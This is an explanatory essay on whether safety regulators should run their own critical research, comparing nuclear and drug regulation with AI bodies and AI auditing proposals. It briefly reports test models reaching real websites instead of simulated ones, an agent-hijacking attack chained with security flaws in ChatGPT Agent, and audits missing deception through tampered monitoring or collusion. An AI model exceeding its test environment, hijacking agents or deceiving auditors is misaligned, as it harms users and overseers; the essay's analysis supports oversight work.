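# Whether a safety regulator should do its own critical research, and how it can check its own judgement

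## What a safety regulator needs to find out and who can do the research

A safety regulator is a public body with legal power to permit, restrict or stop a hazardous activity. Nuclear regulators license reactors, aviation authorities certify aircraft, medicines agencies decide which drugs may go on sale, and bank supervisors limit the risks banks may take. The regulated party is the company or operator whose product or plant the regulator judges.

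A regulator's safety judgements depend on facts, such as how hot reactor fuel gets when a pipe breaks or how often a drug damages the liver. Research is critical when a safety decision depends on its result. A regulator can do this research itself, require or pay others to do it, or leave it to a separate expert body that studies the hazard but doesn't make the decision. Nuclear and medical regulators have faced this choice for decades. Governments now face it for artificial intelligence, where the research is new and most of the people who can do it work for the companies under scrutiny.

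### Which AI bodies can restrict a product

Many public bodies study a hazard without having any power over it. The term "safety body" covers both regulators and institutes that test and advise but cannot permit or forbid anything. Of the three government AI bodies that come up most often in this debate, only the EU's AI Office is a safety regulator.

Legally, the AI Office is the European Commission, the EU's executive, according to the definition published with the EU's AI Act on the reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu. In the Commission's text of the Act, *Article 92* lets the Office evaluate a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many kinds of task) and demand access to it, including its source code. *Article 93* lets the Commission "request" that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the company can be fined under the Act if it doesn't comply. These powers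 took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, and the Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. In September a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases", as Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

This is still a weaker position than a nuclear regulator's. A power plant needs a licence before it starts up, whereas an AI company can release a general-purpose model in Europe without asking the Commission first. A legal right of access has also proved slower in practice than on paper. The EU needed months to get to test Mythos, a model from the US company Anthropic, after US export control orders, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*

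The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before release but cannot block their release. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that "AISI is not a regulator" and that its work depends on voluntary cooperation. The institute, then named the AI Safety Institute (2024), called its work "a secondary check" and said that it did not aim to designate any system as safe. AISI can also lose access to models for reasons unrelated to the companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that AISI had resumed testing frontier models by October 2026, after the US government had blocked access for testing bodies abroad.

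A new clause in Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which MPs were still debating in November 2026, would give ministers some powers over AI, but commentators disagree about how broad they would be. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it as giving them wide discretion to inspect companies and test their models. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes it as a power to gather information after an incident.

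The American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which was recently renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is part of NIST, the federal standards institute. CAISSI makes voluntary agreements with AI developers and leads evaluations of risks such as cyber attacks and chemical weapons, but it cannot stop a developer from releasing a model. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026, but had not published it when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* the following month.

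### Four kinds of research

A reactor cooling test can illustrate the different kinds of research. In most reactors, water carries heat away from the fuel. If a large pipe breaks, much of that water escapes as steam, and the fuel keeps giving off heat even after the chain reaction stops. Emergency pumps then push in fresh water, which has to reach the fuel before the metal tubes around it overheat and fail. A company that wants a licence for a new design must show that the water will get there in time. It can't realistically break a pipe on a working plant to test this, so engineers typically build a scaled-down rig, with electrically heated rods in place of fuel, and use the results to check a computer model of the full-size reactor.

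Before anyone can judge the design, someone has to work out how to measure the hazard. This includes finding out how hot the tubes can get before they fail and which features of the rig must match the real plant for its results to carry over. Product testing then finds out how this particular design behaves when the pipe breaks. In confirmatory research, the regulator does its own tests or calculations to check results that the regulated party has submitted. For example, its engineers might run their own model and compare its peak temperature with the company's. Forward-looking research studies the hazards of technology that nobody has yet submitted for approval, such as a new type of fuel that may appear in an application five years from now.

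*Nuclear Research Programs To Ensure Public Health and Safety* (2001), from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, includes all four among the purposes of research. The agency wanted research where it did not understand safety margins well, had to evaluate proposed designs, or needed independent analyses to support its licensing decisions, and where technical questions might become safety issues.

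AI has a version of each, but far more of the effort goes into working out how to measure the hazard. One recent attempt is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI built in partnership with CAISSI to measure how much a model helps with chemistry that has both harmless and harmful uses. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale tested about 30 frontier models, and the best answered roughly 67% of the dual-use questions accurately. Someone still has to decide what score, on which questions, makes a model too dangerous to release. The Commons committee listed the lack of such thresholds first among the gaps in the UK's arrangements.

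Product testing in AI goes by the name of evaluation, meaning a structured test of what a system can do or tends to do. The AI Safety Institute described several techniques in 2024:

- automated question sets, which are broad but shallow;
- red-teaming, in which experts spend time trying to draw out dangerous abilities and break the model's safeguards;
- human uplift studies, which compare what people can do with the model against what they can do with existing tools such as internet search;
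- agent evaluations, which test systems that plan and act with some independence.

Confirmatory research matters in AI because companies largely assess their own systems. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* summarises evidence to the committee that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them. Under the AI Act, the AI Office can run its own evaluation when the information it has gathered from a company is not enough to judge compliance.

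In an early example of forward-looking research, AISI's in-house team tested a series of language models released between 2021 and 2023 on 101 microbiology questions and found that accuracy rose from about 5% to 60%. The result was a warning about future models, and no decision about any single model depended on it.

Product testing and confirmatory research are nearly always critical research, because the regulator bases decisions to approve or refuse directly on their results. Work on how to measure a hazard is critical whenever the regulator uses the resulting method or limit to decide cases. It may be the most consequential kind, because a mistake in one product test affects only that product, while a wrong temperature limit affects every design the regulator judges by it. Research that looks ahead usually isn't critical at the time, but it becomes critical when a regulator relies on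 it to restrict something or to leave something alone.

Some of this research is dangerous, so choosing who does it partly means choosing who has to contain the danger. Cooling rigs hold water at high pressure and temperature. AI evaluators often remove a model's safeguards to see what it does without them, and the model may then do real harm. In July 2026, some of the models in an AISI test targeted real websites instead of the simulated ones, the newspaper Eastern Eye reported. The institute halted some of its testing and conceded that it should not have given the models unrestricted internet access without closer supervision.

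### Three ways to arrange it

In-house research means research that the safety body designs, directs and interprets, even where contractors run part of it. Suppose a regulator has received the application for the new reactor, and the cooling test still has to be done. If the regulator does its own critical research, its engineers would choose which pipe break to simulate, write the specification for the rig and interpret the temperature readings. A hired laboratory could own the rig, operate the pumps and record the data. The US car-safety agency works in roughly this way. According to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, the agency runs cars with dummies in them into walls, and government researchers analyse the data.

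Under the second arrangement, an outside party does the research. This can be the regulated company, a paid auditor, a non-profit evaluator or a university. The reactor company would build the rig, run the test and submit a report. The regulator would say beforehand what the test has to cover, and its staff would read the report closely and send back questions. If they doubted the result, they could require the company to pay an independent laboratory to repeat the work. The regulator needs fewer researchers this way, but it still needs people who can spot a poor test from a report.

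A separate expert body could run the test instead of the regulator or the licence applicant. A standing public institute would design the experiment, carry it out and write an assessment, which the regulator would use to decide whether to grant the licence. Nuclear specialists call such an institute a technical support organisation. The Commons committee recommends a similar arrangement for AI, with a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could pause high-risk training and delay or prohibit deployment. AISI would supply technical evidence, and ministers would decide which risks society should accept. AISI's tests would still be in-house research for AISI, but the new regulator would be getting them from an outside body.

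Real agencies mix these arrangements. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has its own research office, but the Energy Department's national laboratories do most of the work it sponsors, and universities and private firms do some. The office also runs cooperative projects with the nuclear industry. Under the AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself, or the European Commission can appoint independent experts to do it. The Commission has also recruited a panel of 60 outside scientists, announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), and says that one of the panel's tasks is to alert the AI Office to systemic risks. Even AISI, which has its own strong researchers, worked with the security firm Trail of Bits on its early study of whether language models help novices mount cyber attacks.

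A single test can also combine these arrangements. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, distinguish four ways to get an AI evaluation developed: government does it alone, government works with contractors, third parties do it with grants, or the AI companies do it. They note that developing an evaluation and conducting it are sometimes hard to separate. A regulator might write the questions and let the company run them, or take a university's questions and run them in its own secure facility. Few people want a regulator to do everything or nothing, so those who favour different arrangements among the three disagree about who should design the critical research and say what its results mean.

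### Two ways to be wrong

Whoever does the research, the regulator can make two opposite mistakes: judging something safe when it is not (a false clearance), or judging it unsafe when it is safe (a false alarm). Suppose the temperature limit for the metal tubes is 1,200 °C. If the regulator accepts a calculated peak of 1,100 °C and the true peak is 1,300 °C, it has falsely cleared the reactor. If it refuses a licence because its own cautious model gives 1,250 °C for a design that would peak at 1,100 °C, it has raised a false alarm, and the public goes without a safe power plant.

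If a regulator lowers the limit on the calculated peak temperature to 1,000 °C, it will approve fewer bad designs but reject more good ones. To reduce both kinds of mistake at once, it needs a more accurate estimate of the true temperature, so the quality of the research matters as much as the strictness of the rule.

A second opinion improves an estimate only if it can go wrong in a different way from the first. Suppose the company and the regulator each build a computer model of the pipe break, and both take their steam flow figures from the same old experiment. If that experiment was faulty, the two models may agree closely and both be wrong. This is a shared error, a mistake two assessors make because they use the same data, tools or assumptions. One defence is model validation, in which people who did not build a model check that it is sound and fit for its use. A regulator that states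 its judgements as probabilities can also check its calibration, which is how well those probabilities match how often the events happen. If it gives each of a hundred components a 10% chance of failing within ten years, about ten of them should fail in that time.

All three arrangements also raise the question of who could find the regulator's own mistakes in time, and how. The regulator checks everyone else's work, and if it wrongly clears something as safe, the mistake may go unnoticed until there is an accident.

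## The case for doing critical research inside the regulator

A regulator that can't reproduce a result has to take it on trust. Suppose the company in the cooling example reports a peak fuel temperature of 1,100 °C. The regulator's staff can check the calculations and ask how the engineers measured the temperature. But without their own model or test rig, they can't find out what would happen if the pipe broke somewhere else. They have to ask the company, which decides how thoroughly to investigate.

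Companies have little reason to look for problems that could keep their product off the market. A test that no regulator requires costs money, and a bad result can delay or end the application. Even honest engineers may skip such tests because, after years of work on a design, they believe they already know its weak points. Companies may also keep what they learn to themselves. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, gives the example of oil companies' research on climate change.

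Doing research also helps a regulator keep its expertise. People who never run experiments gradually get worse at judging other people's, so a regulator that does no research may eventually be unable to tell whether a company's report is good or poor.

Doing critical research inside the regulator also means that fewer organisations hold the details of dangerous results, such as a test that shows how an AI model could help someone make a weapon. This only helps if the regulator can contain its own experiments, which AISI failed to do when its test models targeted real websites in July 2026.

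Supporters of in-house research make their strongest case when they argue that the company must prove its product safe, and that the regulator must be able to check for itself the results its decision depends on. They don't need to claim that the regulator should do all the testing.

### How confirmatory research works at the NRC

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had its own research office for half a century. The 1974 law that broke up the Atomic Energy Commission and created the NRC also set up the office. Under *42 USC 5845*, the office recommends the research that the Commission needs for licensing, then does it or contracts for it. Other federal agencies must supply research services when the Commission asks, and the Commission pays them back. The lawmakers who negotiated the final text wanted the NRC to have "an independent capability for developing and analyzing technical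 information", a phrase the NRC quotes in its 2016 project catalogue, *Research Activities FY 2015–FY 2017*.

Confirmatory research usually starts when the staff reviewing a licence application don't want to rely on the applicant's analysis alone on some point, and send the research office a written request. The two offices then agree on the work's scope and deadline. West, Thomas and Iyengar explain in *A Strong and Viable Technical Service Organization* that the research office doesn't start projects without the consent of the Commission or the regulatory offices. According to the NRC, requests from the regulatory offices drive more than three-quarters of the research office's activities.

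The applicant runs its own tests and submits the results. The NRC's researchers have their own computer models of how reactors behave, and they use experiments mainly to check whether they can trust these models. They predict what a test rig will do, run the test, compare the two and correct the model where it was wrong. Then they apply the model to the full-size reactor and compare the result with the applicant's. If the results differ, the licensing staff can ask for an explanation, more tests or a change to the design.

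Sometimes a regulator first identifies a safety question through its own research. After a pipe break, pumps recirculate water collected at the bottom of the reactor building, and debris can clog the screens the water passes through. West and colleagues describe how the NRC's researchers did small studies to see whether chemical reactions in the water could make the clogging worse. The results were worrying enough that the NRC and the industry ran a joint project, after which the NRC did a larger study. That study identified further issues that the companies had to research themselves.

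### The AP600 tests

The best-documented example of the whole process is the AP600, a reactor that the US company Westinghouse designed around 1990. The AP600 relied on gravity and stored pressure instead of the usual emergency pumps. Tanks of cold water sat above the reactor, and valves would open in stages to let out steam until the pressure was low enough for the water to flow in under its own weight. This left fewer machines that could fail, but the forces moving the water were small, so a minor difference in temperature or pressure might slow or stop the flow.

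Westinghouse planned to test the components separately and to test the whole cooling system only at low pressure, in a scaled-down rig at Oregon State University. It thought that the greatest uncertainties arose at low pressure, and that computer models could handle the earlier, high-pressure part of an accident.

The NRC's staff disagreed, partly because of calculations that their own research office had paid for. Some of these simulations showed that the fuel could be uncovered if, for example, water circulated between a tank and a cooling pipe instead of flowing into the reactor, or gas from the emptied tanks kept the pressure too high for more water to enter. In *Integral System Testing Requirements for Westinghouse's AP600 Plant*, Taylor (1992), the agency's most senior staff official, told the commissioners to view these results with "extreme caution" because nobody had fully checked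 the models against test data. He still concluded that Westinghouse should either test the whole system at full height and full pressure or change the design. He pointed out that engineers had fully understood an older family of reactors only after tests of this kind, which were done after the accident at Three Mile Island.

The licensing staff also wanted the NRC to run its own tests. They explained why in a November 1991 request, which Taylor (1992) attached for the commissioners in *Need for NRC-Sponsored Confirmatory Integral System Testing of the Westinghouse AP600 Design*. They argued that the tests would give the agency independent data for checking its models, let it follow up problems that emerged later in the review, and make its staff better at assessing Westinghouse's tests. They also wrote that Westinghouse had to demonstrate that the plant met the safety requirements, while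 the NRC's rig didn't need to copy the plant in every detail and could explore accidents more severe than the plant had to withstand.

According to Taylor's paper, sharing Westinghouse's Oregon State rig looked cheapest for the low-pressure tests, but the staff worried about conflicts of interest and whether the rig would be free in time. They would have preferred a new American rig for the high-pressure tests, but it would have taken about two years to build, and the whole programme would have cost $25–30 million. They had budgeted $5 million, which was roughly their estimate for modifying ROSA, an existing rig in Japan.

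The NRC chose ROSA, with a budget of about $10 million according to a later NRC document. A contractor, EG&G Idaho, had studied whether the rig could stand in for an AP600. According to *Investigation of the applicability and limitations of the ROSA Large-Scale Test Facility*, the rig could reproduce most of the expected behaviour with few modifications, but was less reliable for slow accidents and for those in which the two sides of the plant behaved differently.

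Westinghouse, for its part, offered to add full-height, full-pressure tests at an Italian rig called SPES. The engineers ended up with data on the whole cooling system from three rigs:

| Rig | Who used it to test the AP600 | Conditions | Volume compared with the real plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROSA, Japan | NRC | Full height, full pressure | 1/30 |
| SPES-2, Italy | Westinghouse | Full height, full pressure | 1/395 |
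| Oregon State University, US | Westinghouse and NRC | Reduced height, low pressure | 1/200 |

The regulator's high-pressure rig had about 13 times the volume of the applicant's. Size matters because water flows differently in very narrow pipes, and a small rig loses proportionally more heat through its walls. An error caused by small scale could have affected the applicant's Italian results without affecting the regulator's Japanese ones in the same way.

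*NRC Confirmatory AP600 Safety System Phase I Testing* (Rhee, Kukita and Schultz, 1995) reported 14 tests at ROSA. Half of them simulated small breaks in one of the main cooling pipes, and the others included a complete break of an injection line and a total loss of AC power. The fuel stayed cool in all 14. The violent steam condensation that engineers had feared at the top of the water tanks didn't occur in the simulated accidents, because circulating water had already warmed the tops of the tanks. Circulation between the tanks and the pipes had been one of the worries in the early simulations.

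The tests revealed three things that needed a closer look: possible pressure shocks from condensing steam, a steep temperature difference inside one pipe, and oscillations throughout the system late in the accident. The abstract of *NRC confirmatory AP600 safety system phase I testing* also reports that the researchers found no harmful interactions between the safety systems. Shotkin and Kukita (1997) later reviewed the results for events that pointed to possible delays in lowering the pressure or injecting water.

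Westinghouse applied for certification in June 1992, and the NRC gave its final design approval in September 1998, according to Travers (1999), in *Final Rule*. Certification followed in December 1999. It's hard to say how much the ROSA tests contributed. Rhee and colleagues noted that certification didn't require the NRC to run its own tests, though doing so would give the agency more evidence for its decisions. The applicant's tests had to meet the legal requirements, and the NRC's *Review Plan for AP600 and SBWR Testing Programs* made the licensing office responsible for judging them, with help from the researchers.

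The early calculations probably changed more than the expensive ROSA experiment did. They helped the staff argue for tests that Westinghouse had not planned, some of which it then added. The ROSA tests mostly showed that the AP600 coped with the accidents the staff had worried about. That was also valuable, because a regulator with only the early simulations might have insisted on an unnecessary redesign. In-house research can therefore reduce false alarms as well as mistaken approvals. The case can't show whether the final verdict was right, because no utility ever built an AP600.

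The NRC could also reuse what it had learned. When Westinghouse proposed the AP1000, a larger version of the AP600, NRC reviewers found that the company had not shown that the AP600 tests covered all the conditions needed to check its computer models. The main gap was in how much water the escaping steam would carry out of the reactor. The NRC then sponsored eight tests at Oregon State that simulated more severe accidents, in a rig modified to represent the AP1000.

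### How much of the work contractors do

Very little of the AP600 testing took place in the NRC's own buildings. A Japanese government institute owned and ran ROSA, and a contractor in Idaho assessed whether the rig was suitable. The three people who reported the results came from the NRC, the Japanese institute and a US national laboratory. For the low-pressure tests, the NRC used the same university facility as Westinghouse, although it had earlier worried about conflicts of interest.

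The NRC reported in 2016 that its research office had about 220 staff, around 30% of them with doctorates, and spent about $50 million a year on contracted work. West and colleagues say that the agency can share the cost of an experiment with industry but remains responsible for interpreting the data and making the regulatory decision.

The arrangement works only while the regulator has enough experts to direct the contractors. In 2000 and 2001, the NRC asked a panel of 17 people from industry, government, universities and public interest groups to review its research. The agency's *Role and Direction of Nuclear Regulatory Research* (2001) summarises their views. Most thought that the research office needed more experienced specialists of its own, because departures and budget cuts had steadily reduced its expertise in some areas. Most also wanted it to do more joint research with industry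 and other governments, since many test facilities were ageing or closing. They thought the NRC could use research that it didn't manage, as long as it helped to plan the work and set the objectives.

### Which AI tests a public body should run itself

Stein and colleagues, whose study appeared in 2024, tried to work out when a public body should do the checking and when a private auditor could. They compared nine arrangements, mostly American:

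- safety certification of civil aircraft;
- approval of devices that emit radio waves;
- cybersecurity at nuclear plants, at government contractors and in the electricity grid (three separate cases);
- audits of large online platforms in the EU;
- audits of public companies' annual reports;
- risk monitoring of financial securities;
- approval of medical software.

Each case was scored on features such as how severe and uncertain the risks were, how hard it was to verify a company's claims, and how sensitive the information was. Public bodies tended to be more involved where these scores were high and a few large companies dominated the market. They did much of the work in aviation and nuclear cybersecurity, while private parties did most of it for radio devices, which are numerous, fairly harmless and easy to test.

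From this pattern the researchers derived a three-step logic for deciding who should audit:

1. **Is the audit critical?** If the risks are severe or poorly understood, or the audit involves sensitive information, the auditor should be a public body or someone whom a public body appoints. Companies should choose their own auditors only when the risks are well understood and the test is standardised.
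2. **Who can do it efficiently?** This depends on how many audits there will be, how rare the necessary skills are, and who has or could build the capacity. Private auditors become more attractive when there are many audits and little sensitive information.
3. **Which auditor fits?** The first two answers determine how much independence and capacity the auditor needs, and the policymaker picks the type of auditor that has them.

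For AI, they recommend that public bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical evaluations, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. Private auditors under public oversight could check how a company is run, how secure its systems are, and how its models do on standard question sets. They would allow outside experts in even the critical evaluations, as long as a public body appoints them. This is close to what the NRC does with its contractors.

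The study also estimates that a public body in a jurisdiction the size of the US would need hundreds of staff for AI auditing. The researchers took staff numbers from agencies in comparable industries and scaled them to the American generative AI market, which they put at $25 billion. They assume some tests would need up to a dozen people for a single threat. They call these figures rough and accept that the size of an industry doesn't necessarily determine how many audits it needs.

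A bigger limitation, which the study acknowledges, is that it doesn't measure whether any of the nine arrangements works. It assumes that an arrangement is effective when the type of auditor suits the type of risk, then uses existing practice to determine which auditors suit which risks. If aviation regulators do too little or too much of their own testing, the method would carry that mistake over to AI. The nuclear case also concerns cybersecurity audits, so the study has no direct equivalent of the AP600 experiments. The study offers a sensible way to divide up the work, but it is weak evidence that public testing catches more dangers than private testing would.

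### What the UK and US institutes can do now

AISI is AI's closest equivalent to the NRC's research office, although it has no licensing staff to send it requests. In 2025 it reported a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. That puts it at the low end of what Stein and colleagues thought necessary, and the science it works on is far younger. Its American counterpart, CAISI, has been much smaller. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in 2024, about a fifth of what the NRC's research office spent on contracts in a typical year.

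Both institutes depend on voluntary agreements, so neither can insist on a particular test as the NRC's staff could with Westinghouse. Such arrangements can also be fragile, as when AISI temporarily lost access to frontier models.

Even so, the institutes have found things that developers missed. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that can operate a computer for its user. OpenAI's engineers had at first thought the flaws impossible to exploit, but the government researchers combined them with an attack that hijacks the AI agent, and their method succeeded about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer session and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

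This case shows the benefit that supporters of in-house research expect. The company had the same information and reached the wrong conclusion, and outsiders with different skills corrected it. The case doesn't show that the outsiders had to work for the government, since a capable private firm might have found the same flaws. The institute also depended on OpenAI's cooperation to run the test and to fix the flaws the institute found.

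### A single international laboratory

Some proposals would go much further and give a public body a monopoly on the most dangerous research. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium in 2023. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. The consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would enforce a ban on everyone else. It would put safety first, work under tight security and share the benefits among its members. Companies could still build AI for narrow purposes.

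Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, had described a similar idea in the *Financial Times* a few months earlier. He imagined an "island", a highly secure facility where researchers would work on the most powerful systems. Nothing would be able to leave until they had proved it safe. Hogarth soon became chair of the government taskforce that grew into AISI.

The argument for a monopoly is that testing a finished product may come too late. If training a system is itself dangerous, a regulator that waits for an application has already allowed the risky part to happen. A single laboratory would also remove the commercial race that pushes companies to cut corners, and would give far fewer people access to the most hazardous results.

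However, the proposal gives up much of what made the AP600 tests useful. Westinghouse and the NRC had different rigs and different interests, so each could catch the other's mistakes. A consortium that builds the only advanced systems would have no equally capable outsider to check it, though it could set up rival teams internally. It would also be developing the technology it was supposed to keep safe. Hausenloy and colleagues leave aside whether governments would agree to the ban and how they would enforce it, although the plan depends on both.

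### Pay, speed and political cuts

Critics of in-house research often say that governments can't pay enough to attract good researchers, and in AI this is a serious problem. AISI has advertised technical posts at up to £145,000 a year, which is high for the British civil service but far below what leading AI companies pay their senior researchers. It has still hired people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so pay isn't the only thing that matters to these recruits. A regulator can also use experts it doesn't employ. Stein and colleagues suggest keeping a pool of approved experts from universities and companies, with contracts agreed in advance so that they can start quickly. The regulator would still need enough senior staff of its own to choose the experiments and understand the results, and they are the hardest to recruit.

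Speed is a harder problem. The NRC wanted its ROSA results before it finished assessing the AP600, which it originally expected to do in November 1994. Rhee and colleagues reported the full set of 14 tests in 1995, in time for the decision only because the review ran until 1998. An AI company may release several generations of models in that time.

One reply is that a regulator can do much of the work before any application arrives. In 1989, three years before Westinghouse applied for approval of its AP600 reactor, the NRC began to study whether its computer models could simulate the design. AI institutes can likewise build test environments in advance and reuse them across models, although they must keep making the tests harder as the models improve.

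Taylor also told the commissioners that the NRC could finish some of its confirmatory research after certifying the design. He thought this acceptable because the research would only confirm safety margins that the staff had already relied on. Finishing research after approval works better for reactors than for AI. Certifying a reactor design doesn't put fuel in a reactor, and a plant takes years to build, so a late result can still prevent harm, whereas an AI model can reach millions of people on the day of its release.

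In-house research is also exposed to politics. In July 2025, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that it would close its Office of Research and Development, which had about 1,500 staff at the start of that year and studied hazards such as air pollution and toxic chemicals. The agency planned to move some scientists to other offices, including a new one under its administrator. A government that wants weaker rules can get them this way, by removing the people who produce the evidence for strict ones.

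Paying outsiders to do the research doesn't protect it from cuts, since a government can cancel contracts and university grants at least as easily as it can close an office. Legal protection helps to some extent. Congress wrote the NRC's research office into law, so abolishing it would take another law. But Congress can underfund an office without abolishing it, and the panel that reviewed the NRC's research in 2001 generally agreed that its funding had fallen to a "dangerously low level". Charging the regulated companies makes a regulator less dependent on the yearly budget, and the NRC was already recovering its costs this way. Several members of the panel objected that companies shouldn't have to pay for research on hazards that might never arise.

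## The case for relying on outside parties

A levy makes companies pay for safety research but leaves the regulator in charge of it. People who favour outside research agree that whoever profits from a hazardous product should pay to show that it's safe. They also want the company to produce the evidence itself or hire someone who can.

Requiring a company to prove that its product is safe gives it a reason to pay for research quickly, because it can't sell the product until the question is settled. If the regulator had to prove that the product is dangerous, the company could keep selling it in the meantime. The company still has little reason to look for problems that nobody has asked about, so the regulator has to say in advance what the proof must contain.

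Companies also tend to know more than regulators do. Their engineers built the product, and they own the test equipment and years of data.

Several outside teams may also make different mistakes, so if three laboratories test the same product with their own methods and data, an error by one may stand out against the other two. A regulator that only judges evidence also has no results of its own to defend. If its engineers had run a reactor cooling test, a reviewer who found a fault in it would have to criticise colleagues.

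These are good arguments, but they hold only if the outsiders report what they find, which depends heavily on who chooses them, who pays them and who checks their work.

### Drug companies and the burden of proof

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires a drug company to show that its drug is safe and that it works. The company designs and pays for the clinical trials, usually after discussing the plan with the agency. As Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recount in *Frontier AI Auditing*, approval before sale became mandatory only after a medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937. The requirement to prove that drugs work followed the thalidomide tragedy of 1957–61.

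The FDA can check a company's summary of its trials for itself. Companies generally submit their main trial data patient by patient, so the agency's statisticians can rerun the analysis. They might check whether the benefit disappears under a different statistical method, or when they count the patients who dropped out. Inspectors also visit some of the hospitals and compare the submitted data with the original records.

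With access to a trial's raw data, a regulator can raise a serious doubt about the results and outsiders can settle it without a new trial, as happened with the diabetes drug Avandia. In 2010 an FDA reviewer went through individual patient records from a large trial run by the manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline. He concluded that the trial's staff had mishandled possible heart problems, mostly in ways that favoured the drug. The FDA restricted Avandia and made the company pay for researchers at Duke University to re-examine the trial independently. Their results largely matched the original ones, and the FDA lifted most of the restrictions in 2013.

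However, re-analysis can only find what the trial recorded. If a company tests a drug for six months, no statistical method will reveal a side effect that takes two years to appear. The FDA then has to ask for another trial and wait for the results.

An AI regulator that wanted to copy the FDA would first need the power to refuse approval before release, which the EU's AI Office, AISI and CAISI all lack. It would also need an equivalent of the patient records the FDA reviews, probably the full transcripts of test runs, because a score alone doesn't show whether a model failed because it lacked the ability or because the testing software broke.

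### Research that the regulator orders and the operator pays for

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) shares the work with industry. The Energy Act 2013 allows it to carry out research or commission it. The heads of its specialist teams regularly look for gaps in their fields and propose projects. ONR turns the proposals into specifications and discusses them with the nuclear industry and research organisations. Where it thinks this appropriate, it invites industry to commission the work and share the results. Otherwise ONR commissions the research itself, publishes the results and usually charges the companies concerned.

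When ONR commissions a project, it works much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does when directing research at the national laboratories. The main difference is that ONR may first give industry the chance to run the research. This saves the regulator effort and makes use of the operators' data, but it suits some questions better than others. Operators can sensibly manage a study of how deposits build up on reactor fuel. But ONR also uses research to explore the assumptions behind companies' safety submissions, and it would make little sense to leave that research to the companies.

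Each year, ONR evaluates the research it commissions against the government auditors' criteria of economy, efficiency and effectiveness. It occasionally sends a sample to independent reviewers, particularly when a study might change what the regulator expects of companies or when experts disagree. Those reviews are probably the better safeguard, since an efficient project can still produce wrong results.

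### Private auditors for AI companies

Brundage and colleagues want accredited private auditors, with access to confidential information, to check the safety claims and test the systems of the companies that build the most advanced AI. The auditors would look beyond individual models. If they tested only a company's best-known product, they might correctly find it well controlled but miss a riskier model that only staff use, or a safety filter that the company relaxed a week after the test.

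Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments could do most AI auditing themselves. AI systems change quickly, and auditors need specialist skills and long access to commercial secrets. Most governments struggle to hire and keep enough experts, and to adapt when the technology changes. Brundage and colleagues also don't want a single institution to have too much power over AI oversight. They still think governments should set minimum standards, supervise the auditors and punish bad work, as they do in financial auditing.

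The argument about skills is weaker than it looks. Brundage and colleagues themselves cite the British and American government institutes, which found problems that developers fixed before release. They also accept that private auditing lacks qualified people and would need training programmes and academics. Private firms can pay more and hire faster, but they would recruit from the same small pool. Some of the co-authors work for organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, which already test AI systems and would probably gain from more auditing.

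Their proposal has four "AI Assurance Levels", which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. The cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Duration and access | What the auditors could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several versions of one system, and some internal documents | Deliberate concealment; abilities that only sophisticated testing would reveal | $300,000–600,000 |
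| 2: moderate | Months; some access to internal workings, safety records and staff across the company | Problems in areas they didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Several years; full access to all models, and authority to examine anything | Deception that involves tampered monitoring or collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous; several independent teams, surprise inspections and hardware checks | Entirely new methods of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

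Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered only level 1 achievable immediately. They thought level 3 might be possible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

At the two lower levels, auditors could catch errors and sloppy practice but would probably miss deliberate deception, so a regulator relying on such an audit would still depend heavily on the honesty of the organisation being audited.

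The higher levels need much more public involvement. At level 3, someone other than the audited company has to pay for the audit, and an oversight body can inspect it. At level 4, Brundage and colleagues think the government would probably have to take part, because some of the information concerns national security. Their view is fairly close to that of Stein and colleagues, who wanted public bodies to do the most critical evaluations or appoint the evaluators.

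Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after accounting scandals such as the collapse of the energy company Enron. The AI version would be a non-profit, so it could pay staff more than government does, but its standards would need final government approval. It would accredit auditors, inspect their work and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. It could check an audit by giving a second auditor the same access and comparing the results. Many of its board members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries, to keep those industries from controlling it.

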